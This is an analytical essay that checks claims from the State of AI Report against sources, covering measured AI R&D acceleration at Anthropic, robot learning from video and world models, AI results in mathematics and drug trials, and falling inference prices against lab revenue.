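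Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that recursive self-improvement had already begun across the industry, according to PyTorchKR, and gave this as a reason to slow down. His position is compatible with Benaich's because they define the term differently. Amodei's definition can include people using AI to build a better model, which then helps them more, while Benaich's requires a loop that continues without them. Self-improvement in Amodei's sense can speed up progress a great deal long before Benaich's version exists, so it is not very reassuring that nobody has shown full autonomy.

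The best evidence on the looser kind appeared four weeks after the State of AI Report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The central estimate was a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score.

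METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing didn't explain it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI and moved at 2 times with it, so AI contributed a factor of roughly 1.7. If the 26% in Anthropic's index were a share of working time, the tasks Claude led in August could have contributed a factor of at most 1.35. The rest would have to come from joint work, more tasks passing to Claude since then, or agents doing useful work that nobody would have done otherwise.

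The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other labs lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible reasons for that drop. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Progress may also be slower on messier work than on well-specified tasks, which AI learns most easily because a computer can check the answers.

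Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the removals covered most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR took no payment. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which would give it a reason to make its progress look fast.

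Anthropic's self-reported figures deserve suspicion, but they may be too low as well as too high. Here, Anthropic said less in public than its own numbers supported. Its August risk report stated that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

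None of this shows whether the acceleration will sustain itself. Suppose better AI doubles the speed of research, the resulting models add another 50%, and the next ones add 25%, with each gain half as large as the last. Research then levels off at just under five times its original speed. If each gain is instead as large as the last, research keeps speeding up until something else runs short, such as chips or electricity. Both scenarios begin with the same doubling, so we can't distinguish them by comparing only two periods.

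METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. Bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes are hard to see in advance, because a step that takes 5% of the time today only starts to limit progress once the other steps have become fast. Benaich predicts that an AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led research within a year. This would be a better test than any extrapolation, since a team can't pass it with fast coding alone.

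## Robots and world models

Benaich thinks robotics "is approaching its GPT-2 moment", as new models, hardware and ways of collecting data come together. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. It was trained only to predict the next word on web pages, but it turned out to have some ability at other tasks. It answered questions on a passage about as well as some systems trained on thousands of examples, and it summarized an article if the user typed "TL;DR:" below it. But it was very unreliable. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and without a passage to consult, it got only about 4% of factual questions right.

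A robot at this stage would attempt unfamiliar jobs after broad training on other ones, but often fail. The usual method is to train a robot separately for each job. For a moderately complex task, this takes tens to hundreds of hours of recordings made in the conditions where the robot will work, according to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*.

Robotics companies use the comparison more freely than Benaich, who writes only of "approaching" a GPT-2 moment. Odyssey's *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* had already claimed that an earlier Odyssey model reached that moment. Skild AI compares its own advance with GPT-3, which could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and calls GPT-2 a research prototype.

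The comparison also suggests a timetable, since ChatGPT followed GPT-2 within four years, but this part of it is weaker. OpenAI could train GPT-2 on text already on the web, but there is no comparable stock of robot movements. Someone has to produce the data by steering a robot by hand or wearing a camera while working, and Skild spends three dollars checking its data for every dollar it spends collecting it. Benaich also misjudged the pace of robotics in 2024, when he predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall off.

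### Learning a task from one video

Benaich's main evidence is Skild's model S1. In pre-training, Skild trained S1 to predict the right movements for the robot it controlled from a demonstration of each task, sometimes filmed in a different place or performed by a different kind of body. Doing this well required inferring the demonstrator's goal. A person can now record a video of a new task, and S1 will attempt it with no change to its weights. It has potted a plant, cooked pancakes, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit, in runs of up to ten minutes. The robot started potting the plant 11 minutes after the recording began, though setting up the scene had taken another 22 minutes.

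For comparison with S1, Skild trained a second model that took its instructions in words. Both models had the same computing power and the same data, up to 100,000 hours of recordings. On tasks that weren't in the training data, S1 scored 66% and the second model scored 9%.

Skild ran the test itself, on its own sets of tasks, and decided which tasks counted as unseen. It seems to have taken some care in choosing them. Skild's Deepak Pathak told The Robot Report that after the robot flipped a pancake, the company searched all its data for an example of flipping and found none.

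Skild calculated the 66% by averaging S1's success over the steps of each task, so it is not the share of tasks that S1 completed. When the robot failed at a step, a person fixed the problem so that it could try the next one. If a robot makes coffee in five steps and manages four, three and three of them over three runs, it has succeeded at 10 steps out of 15, or 67%, without once making coffee by itself. It would also have scored 67% if it had made two perfect cups and failed at every step of the third.

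Benaich and The Rundown AI both call the measure "cumulative", which could suggest that steps after a failure don't count. The example counts them, following Skild's own description. The Rundown AI also points out that the score doesn't measure how often the robot could finish a whole job without help. If each step had an independent 66% chance of success, a robot would complete a ten-step task alone less than 2% of the time. The real rate could be much higher if S1's failures cluster in a few difficult tasks, but Skild gives no completion rate.

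The comparison with the second model is more reliable because both models had the same help and the same scoring. But they received very different amounts of information, since a video shows every step of the task in order, while a written instruction may leave most of them out. The gap between 66% and 9% is therefore good evidence that showing a robot a new task works better than describing it, but less direct evidence for Benaich's claim that broader pre-training helps robots with unfamiliar tasks.

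The smaller training runs in the same experiment provide better evidence for that claim. On familiar tasks, the language-prompted model led S1 by 53% to 43% after 1,000 hours of data, but S1 overtook it as the data grew. On unfamiliar tasks, S1 improved quickly with more data, while the language-prompted model improved only slowly. So broad pre-training does seem to help, provided that it also teaches the robot to follow a demonstration.

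S1 still follows its demonstration rather closely. It still worked when Skild moved objects or replaced them with similar ones, but it performed significantly worse when the new layout required the opposite arm from the one in the video.

Skild also estimated that the language-prompted model needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1 with a single video. The Rundown AI puts that at 50 to 100 hours of steering a robot by hand. With 2,000 demonstrations, the language-prompted model reached 86%, well above S1. A factory that repeats one job all year would probably do better to collect the 2,000 demonstrations. S1's method makes more sense where the job keeps changing, as in a home.

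### How a driver practices in a world model

World models offer another way to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. Jeff Hawke, Odyssey's technology chief, explains in Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming it* that these models produce possible futures one step at a time. A driving model might take the current camera image and the action "steer slightly left", and produce the image the camera would record a moment later. Repeating this step produces a simulated drive.

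Training in simulation helps with a well-known weakness of learning by imitation. Suppose an AI driver has learned from recordings of people passing parked vans, and drifts half a meter too close to one. The people in the recordings hardly ever made this mistake, so the driver has few examples of how to correct it and may move even closer. In a simulation, it can make the mistake and try different responses. Developers can then adjust its weights to favor the actions that ended well.

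GAIA-4, from Benaich's portfolio company Wayve, turns recorded driving scenes into simulations of this kind. The AI driver's steering and braking change what it sees next, but other road users keep to their recorded paths. For example, if the driver brakes for a child where the original car drove on, a van behind it would keep its recorded speed and hit the car. If developers count this as a crash, the driver learns that braking is dangerous. If they ignore it, the driver learns nothing about the traffic behind it. The driver also can't find out whether anyone would let it in when it signals, which is a large part of driving in a city.

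Recorded traffic doesn't react to an AI driver, but the driver can still use it to practice staying on the road and avoiding obstacles. Developers can also add traffic that reacts, but they then need a good model of how other people drive. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) used recorded drives to build interactive worlds in which an AI driver learned by trial and error. In benchmark tests with recorded traffic and with reactive traffic, the AI driver scored higher than the original human drives.

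Companies outside Benaich's portfolio are also building world models. In February, Google's sister company Waymo (2026) presented one that can start from a real event and continue it with generated images and laser-scanner data. In one example, the car has to evade a vehicle coming the wrong way, which would be too dangerous to practice on a public road. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that simulates interactive worlds in real time.

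Success in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. Stanford HAI reported this year that robots had reached 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, but succeeded in only 12% of real household tasks. This gap is a good reason to want results from real robots, but it doesn't measure what simulation leaves out, because the tasks differ.

### Odyssey-3 and the missed grasp

Odyssey-3 uses a world model to control the machine directly. It first learns from video how scenes change, then learns from a few demonstrations how a particular machine moves, according to *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다* (송, 2026).

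In Odyssey's experiments, robot arms learned tasks from tens of hours of demonstrations and recovered from missed grasps, although no demonstration showed such a recovery. A robot that only copies movements might miss an object and still move its empty gripper to the box. Odyssey-3 may do better because ordinary video contains many examples of people dropping things and picking them up again. Benaich infers that robots may need fewer demonstrations of every situation they could meet, which seems reasonable as a tentative conclusion. Neither he nor the launch coverage reports what share of missed grasps the robot recovered from.

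Video also leaves out much of the information a robot needs. When a hand opens a jar, the camera shows how the hand moves but not how hard it grips, how heavy the jar is or when the lid begins to loosen. The model may learn some of this from robot demonstrations, but Odyssey hopes to use less of this expensive data.

Odyssey released the model on 8 October, the same day as the State of AI Report, so Benaich praised a portfolio company's product before the public could try it. *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (Popa, 2026) reports that a car drove on real roads in India after about 20 hours of driving data, and that the robot company Flexion used the model to build humanoid controls that kept working when the lighting changed. Odyssey says the model also had the highest reported score, 66.1, on a test in which models continue videos of physics experiments.

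That score uses the best of eight attempts at each task. A model that succeeds one time in four will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time. Counting only the best attempt is fine for a video generator, because the user can pick the best clip, but a robot holding a glass has only one attempt.

By early December, Odyssey said it had licensed the model to more than ten companies in two months. Song describes a newer demonstration in which two robot arms had to turn on a lamp. The model inferred that the lamp needed plugging in first, and when one arm couldn't turn the plug the right way, it passed the plug to the other. Running the model for this task cost about 20 cents, which is currently hard to justify for something so simple, but Odyssey expects the price to fall.

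### Robots at work

The largest deployment in the report is Waymo's, with 220 million driverless miles, according to PyTorchKR. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from late August, gives a slightly lower figure. In 2025, Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, according to Stanford HAI. The mileage shows that the cars can work without a driver on a large scale, but measuring their safety would require comparing their crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads. Waymo says its safety data show that its cars are making roads safer.

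Waymo's driver is a specialist that took many years to build. It shows how reliable a robot can become when a company concentrates on one job, but we can't learn much about a GPT-2 moment from its success. Wayve is at an earlier stage with Mercedes-Benz, whose cars should get its driver within two years under a September agreement (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*).

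*DrivingBench*, a test of general-purpose language models by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, comes closer to Benaich's comparison. The models steered, accelerated and braked a real Toyota Corolla around a course of traffic cones, one command at a time, with a person ready to stop the car. Each model had up to three attempts in the same chat, so it could learn from its mistakes without any change to its weights. Claude Fable 5.1 never got past 45% of the course. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, covering 135 meters in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, which is slower than walking.

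## Mathematics and drug discovery

Benaich writes that AI is "solving mathematical problems that resisted professional researchers". As evidence, he cites Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems. Epoch had recorded nine solutions, four by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

### How Epoch's collection works

Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four tiers of importance, which Benaich does not distinguish in his count. A problem in the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", should be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams should have worked on it. A solution in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

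A problem can be hard for professional mathematicians without being very important. The first open problem that AI solved on Epoch AI's FrontierMath was a conjecture from a 2019 paper. The paper's two authors had tried several times to prove it, according to Epoch's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch removed the problem in July after deciding that it didn't belong even in the lowest tier.

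Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that tests proposed solutions, so Epoch accepts only problems whose answers a computer can check. Solving one usually means finding a particular mathematical object. A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. This requirement excludes many of the most important questions in mathematics, and Epoch concedes that AI may turn out to be especially good at the kind of problem that remains.

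Epoch wanted the collection to show how often AI succeeds and fails, which a list of famous successes can't do. The collection had 50 problems at the end of July, so nine solutions would be 18%. Epoch guesses that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable, and leaving those out would raise the share to 20% to 30%. Anybody can send in a solution after any number of failed attempts, so these percentages aren't the success rate of any one model.

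The split between four and five is less reliable than the total. Until 16 September, Epoch's policy was to credit AI only with solutions it had found entirely by itself, and to credit people with the rest. It then added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. The five solutions Benaich counts as joint fall into this category, which was three weeks old when he published. Human and AI contributions can also be hard to separate. In August, Epoch credited people with one solution partly because an author had said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the two.

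### The missing Hadamard matrix

One of the solved problems is easy to state. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one with four rows:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

The second and third rows, for example, agree in the first and last positions and differ in the middle two. Cook's *Hadamard Codes and Sphere Packing* mentions that NASA used a grid with 32 rows to send photos from the Mariner 9 spacecraft in 1971. Rows that differ in so many places make good code words because a receiver can still tell which row the sender meant after noise flips a few signs.

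A Hadamard matrix with more than two rows must have a number of rows divisible by four. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every such number, but since 2005 the smallest size with no known matrix had been 668. On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and two colleagues announced that, with Claude's help, they had found matrices for 668 and the other eleven missing sizes below 2,000.

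Checking the answer means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a computer almost no time. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes doing it on a phone with about 20 lines of code that an AI agent wrote.

Finding the matrix is much harder. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) shows that four sequences of 166 signs and a simple border determine the whole grid. That leaves 664 signs to choose, or about 10^200 combinations, so nobody could have found the matrix by trying them all.

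The announcement gave the matrices but didn't explain how the team found them, which Nechita considers the one convincing objection to it. Mathematicians want methods they can use elsewhere. Egan and colleagues had to work backwards from the finished matrices, but learned something from them. They also built matrices for 16 larger sizes that were still open in the published literature. The smallest open size is now 2,396.

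Without an account of the method, it is also hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Epoch first provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. By September it had changed the label to a human-AI collaboration, again provisionally, according to a reference in *A computational framework for multidimensional loop-cocyclic Hadamard matrices* (2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

In October, OpenAI overshadowed the nine solutions by releasing 722 manuscripts at once, all written by an unreleased model. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the manuscripts contain 372 groups of related results from about 4,000 attempted problems. If each group settles roughly one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them, though it attempted thousands of problems rather than 50.

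One of the October results was an AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on one line, which keeps the error small. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate could miss by at most about 1.1 million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows some zeros off the line, but only within a fixed distance that is smaller than mathematicians could previously guarantee. Human experts had already worked through the AI's proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What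 Happens Now?* (2026).

A month later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts that Claude had tried the problem in August at a staff member's request and failed. Claude did raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution than the week before. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, and a panel of forecasters with strong track records had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another of them by the end of the year at 10%, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

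Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the previous ones. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed that all the steps are valid. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to make sure the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. For that, they only need to read the statement and its definitions.

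Understanding the proof will take much longer. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). In July, Epoch had observed that even AI's most impressive mathematics applied known techniques, and that inventing new theory would be a significant further step. Mathematicians can't yet tell whether the Riemann proof contains new theory.

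Benaich chose a careful source in Epoch's collection, which has a clear rule for what counts as solved. But that rule could never have admitted this result, the most famous of the year, because a verifier could confirm a zero off the line but can't confirm that there are none. His claim about mathematics now has much stronger support than the nine solutions gave it.

### From a molecule to a medicine

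The evidence in medicine is at a much earlier stage. Benaich writes that AI-assisted drug discovery is "finally reaching late-stage clinical development", and names two drugs in Phase 3 trials and one entering Phase 2b. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people before a regulator considers approving it:

- Phase 1 is mainly about safety. A few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug at different doses, and researchers look for side effects and measure how long it stays in the body.
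- Phase 2 looks for the first signs that the drug helps patients, typically in up to a few hundred of them. Companies often split it into a small Phase 2a, to see whether there is any effect, and a larger Phase 2b, to find the right dose.
- Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. It is large enough to measure the benefit properly and to reveal less common side effects.

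AI did a different job in each of Benaich's three examples.

| Drug | Disease | Use of AI | Stage in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Engineering an antibody | Recruiting for Phase 3 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Choosing a target and designing a molecule | Recruiting for Phase 3 |
| ENV-294 | Eczema and asthma | Searching natural compounds | Entering Phase 2b |

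GB-0895, from Generate:Biomedicines, is an antibody that blocks TSLP, a protein that helps set off inflammation in the airways. Doctors already treat severe asthma with tezepelumab, another antibody against TSLP, so they know that blocking it can help. This improves the drug's chances, but it also means a success would show that AI can help engineer a good antibody, not that it can discover a new way to treat a disease. The first Phase 3 trial began on 3 December 2025. Severe asthma trials usually count attacks over a year. If this one does too, patients who joined in October 2026 won't finish before late 2027.

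Rentosertib is a more ambitious test because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target protein, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. The disease has no known cure and kills about 40,000 people a year in the United States, according to Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising*.

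A Phase 2a trial divided 71 patients among a placebo and several dosing schedules, and measured how much air they could breathe out after a deep breath. IntuitionLabs reports that over 12 weeks this rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the group with the highest single dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group. A gain is encouraging in a disease where the lungs normally only get worse. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and in a group of 18, one patient who improved by 500 milliliters would raise the average by 28. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

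Insilico registered the 320-patient Phase 3 trial in July, with a planned start at the end of August. Trials in this disease often follow patients for a year, and recruitment takes time, so a result before 2028 seems unlikely.

ENV-294 is at an earlier stage. Its developer Enveda, in which Benaich has a stake, uses AI to search the chemistry of plants and other living things for possible medicines. Phase 2b should show which dose works best and whether the effect is large enough to justify a Phase 3 trial.

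### What recruiting for Phase 3 shows

A Phase 3 trial starts recruiting only after a company has found the earlier results promising enough to pay for a larger trial and regulators have considered the risks to patients acceptable. The trial is meant to find out whether the drug works, so recruitment isn't evidence that it does. If doctors already knew the drug was better than a placebo, it would be hard to justify giving anyone the placebo.

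According to IntuitionLabs, a 2024 analysis by the consulting firm BCG found that AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 in 80% to 90% of cases but Phase 2 in only about 40%, which is close to the industry's historical average. The researchers who published rentosertib's Phase 2a results also warned that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 about as often as others. One explanation is that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but a well-designed molecule still fails if it targets the wrong protein. Benaich writes that better predictions of how molecules interact are helping researchers choose which designs to test in the laboratory, and that he sees this at his portfolio company Profluent. That could save a lot of laboratory work without making the resulting drugs any more likely to help patients.

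Even a success in Phase 3 would be weaker evidence for AI than it may seem. Historically, somewhat more than half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 have succeeded there. If GB-0895 and rentosertib each have an independent 60% chance of success, there is an 84% chance that at least one succeeds. We should therefore expect a success even if AI gives them no advantage. Judging whether AI-discovered drugs do better than others would require results from many more programs.

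AI hasn't yet sped up the industry as a whole. In 2025, average development time matched its longest of the past decade and success rates held steady, according to Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. However, the institute saw an early benefit in programs that use AI. Benaich calls human trials "the ultimate test" and leaves open whether the three medicines are safe and effective.

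### Selling data and models instead of drugs

A biotechnology company that owns a drug usually earns little from it unless the drug does well in trials, and most drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market. Benaich sees "good news for entrepreneurs" in business models that avoid this risk, and gives two examples.

Tempus collects data on cancer patients, such as the genetics of their tumors and how they responded to treatment. It is working with the drug company AstraZeneca and the biotechnology company Pathos to develop a foundation model, a large model that researchers can adapt to many tasks, and it licenses this data for the model. Tempus can earn money from the data even if it never leads to a drug, and it can license the same records to other customers.

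Noetik sells access to "virtual-cell" models, which try to predict how cells will behave, for example how a tumor will react to a drug. The aim is to let researchers try out ideas on a computer before testing them in the laboratory. The drug company GSK has signed a five-year agreement that includes annual fees for using these models in cancer research.

Both arrangements move the risk to the customer. If a virtual cell wrongly predicts that a drug will shrink a tumor, GSK pays for the failed trial and Noetik still receives its annual fee. In return, Noetik gives up most of the profit from owning a successful drug, unless the agreement gives it a share. The fees show that GSK expects the models to be useful, but they are not evidence that the predictions are right. A renewal after five years would be better evidence, since by then GSK will have compared many predictions with its own experiments.

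### How long it takes to check an answer

The Riemann proof took a day to check because it was formalized in Lean, so a computer could test each step. Ordinary proofs take longer to check. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a rival 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and that they are still working through it.

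No one can check a medicine the way Lean checked the proof. More computers will check a long proof faster, but they can't shorten a year spent following a patient in a trial. A company can find patients faster by adding hospitals, but it still has to wait to see how they do.

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up medicine by designing better molecules. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, cutting discovery to one year still leaves nine of the twelve years. Reducing failures would help more, since each failed drug can use up years of trials, but the Phase 2 results so far don't show a drop in failures.

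The delay also makes drug trials a poor guide to what AI can do now. Insilico designed rentosertib around 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Its failure in 2028 would be weak evidence about what the models of 2026 can do, and even a success could greatly understate their abilities.

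## The falling price of inference and the revenue it brings

Inference already brings in tens of billions of dollars a year, and Benaich sees "a vast business" in the making. He cites constant demand from agents, falling prices that make more work worth delegating, and the "astonishing" revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a seller whose prices fall 13-fold in a year has to sell 13 times as much just to keep its revenue level.

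### Why agents need so much inference

A model keeps no memory between calls, so it has to reread the task's history at each step an agent takes.

Suppose a coding job starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of commands and results. The model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 6,000 at the second and 54,000 at the fiftieth. Over 50 steps, a normal length for such a job, this adds up to about 1.5 million tokens, roughly 300 times as many as for one question about the same material. The customer's bill rises less than 300-fold, because many providers charge less for text the model has already processed, and a good harness shortens the history.

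An agent that sorts a company's invoices has to do so every day, so this kind of work brings in revenue for as long as the customer keeps the agent running.

### How Epoch AI measured the price

Benaich takes his price figure from Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of a given level of performance falls by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, a task that used to cost a dollar costs 53 cents after one quarter and about 8 cents after four (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079), which makes it roughly 13 times cheaper than a year earlier.

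Epoch used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond (a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology), FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles. For each benchmark, Epoch picked a score and looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates since 2023. It measured the cost per question, which falls if a provider cuts its price per token, a model needs fewer tokens to find the answer, or a smaller model becomes good enough.

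Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with a new OpenAI model in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop. At Epoch's average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time. The drop is probably so large because the comparison starts soon after models first reached this score. Epoch finds that the price of a new level of performance falls 66% per quarter at first, but only 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

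The rate of decline also depends on the task. Prices fell 50% to 52% per quarter on mathematics but 39% to 43% on game puzzles. On FrontierMath, costs hardly changed for a long time and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). A company that budgets for a 47% drop next quarter could easily find that the cost of its own work falls by less.

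Other researchers also find that the cost of a fixed level of performance is falling rapidly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold drop each year, and CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates a drop of about 30-fold over the past year.

All of these estimates assume that a cheap new model with the same score as an expensive old one is equally good. This may not be true if the new model was trained on the benchmark questions or very similar ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for signs of this in a different set of benchmarks and found them in six of the nine that the test could cover. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, it roughly halved the measured gain in capability, which accounts for the whole fall in price. Epoch's estimate could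 have the same weakness, since it also treats models with the same score as equally good.

### Why the customer's bill need not fall

Zhu's main result is a much slower price decline than Epoch's. From 21,024 list prices for text and code models, Zhu calculated that the per-token price of a model that stays on sale falls only about 7% a year. Adjusted for the rising capability of the models on sale, prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu found no further fall between January and July 2026.

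A 13-fold drop is a fall of 92%, so the two estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers both cheap and expensive models. Epoch also measures the price per answer, while Zhu measures the price per token, so using fewer reasoning tokens lowers only Epoch's figure. Zhu also tried to calculate the price per completed task and couldn't establish that it fell, but had the data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, which is too few to test Epoch's result.

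Epoch's rate therefore applies to customers who accept last year's quality and switch whenever a cheaper model reaches it. Many customers instead want the best model, and a new model usually launches at about the same price as the models it surpasses. The average list price in Zhu's data rose slightly. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell.

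A company might pay 10 cents each for 10,000 answers a month, or $1,000. A year later, at Epoch's rate, the same answers cost $77. But if the company has also found 500 longer jobs for an agent, at $2 each, its bill is $1,077. It gets far more work for its money and still spends more than before. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Spending doesn't always rise, though, and if the company had found only 400 jobs for the agent, its bill would have gone down.

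Anthropic's accounts suggest that its customers mostly behave like this company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts in new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Without them, it would have earned about $17.6 billion instead of $17 billion, so these cuts lowered prices by only about 3%, far less than 47%, though this leaves out customers who moved to a cheaper Claude model or to a competitor.

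### Run rates and actual revenue

Benaich reports that the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion, for example, means that it was earning about $5.4 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion in late August. The two add up to Benaich's total.

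A run rate measures how fast money is coming in rather than how much has come in, and the two differ most at fast-growing companies. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was only about $4.5 billion, according to the figures Epoch AI uses.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results to the company's share-sale filing on 2 November, three and a half weeks after the State of AI Report came out. Revenue between July and September was $17 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, so the $65 billion run rate was accurate. Lee's objection that the revenue figures are self-reported is now much weaker for Anthropic, because a company is liable for false statements in such a filing. The objection still applies to OpenAI, which filed confidentially for a share sale in June.

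The filing also shows that Anthropic is far from having earned $65 billion in a year. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and about $33 billion in the first nine months. To reach $65 billion for the calendar year, it would have to earn nearly twice as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. That looks unlikely, since its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

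A run rate also assumes that customers will keep buying. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by the token can double their use next month or stop altogether. Benaich notes that the run rates cover the labs' whole businesses, but he doesn't mention that they don't account for costs.

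### How much more are the labs selling?

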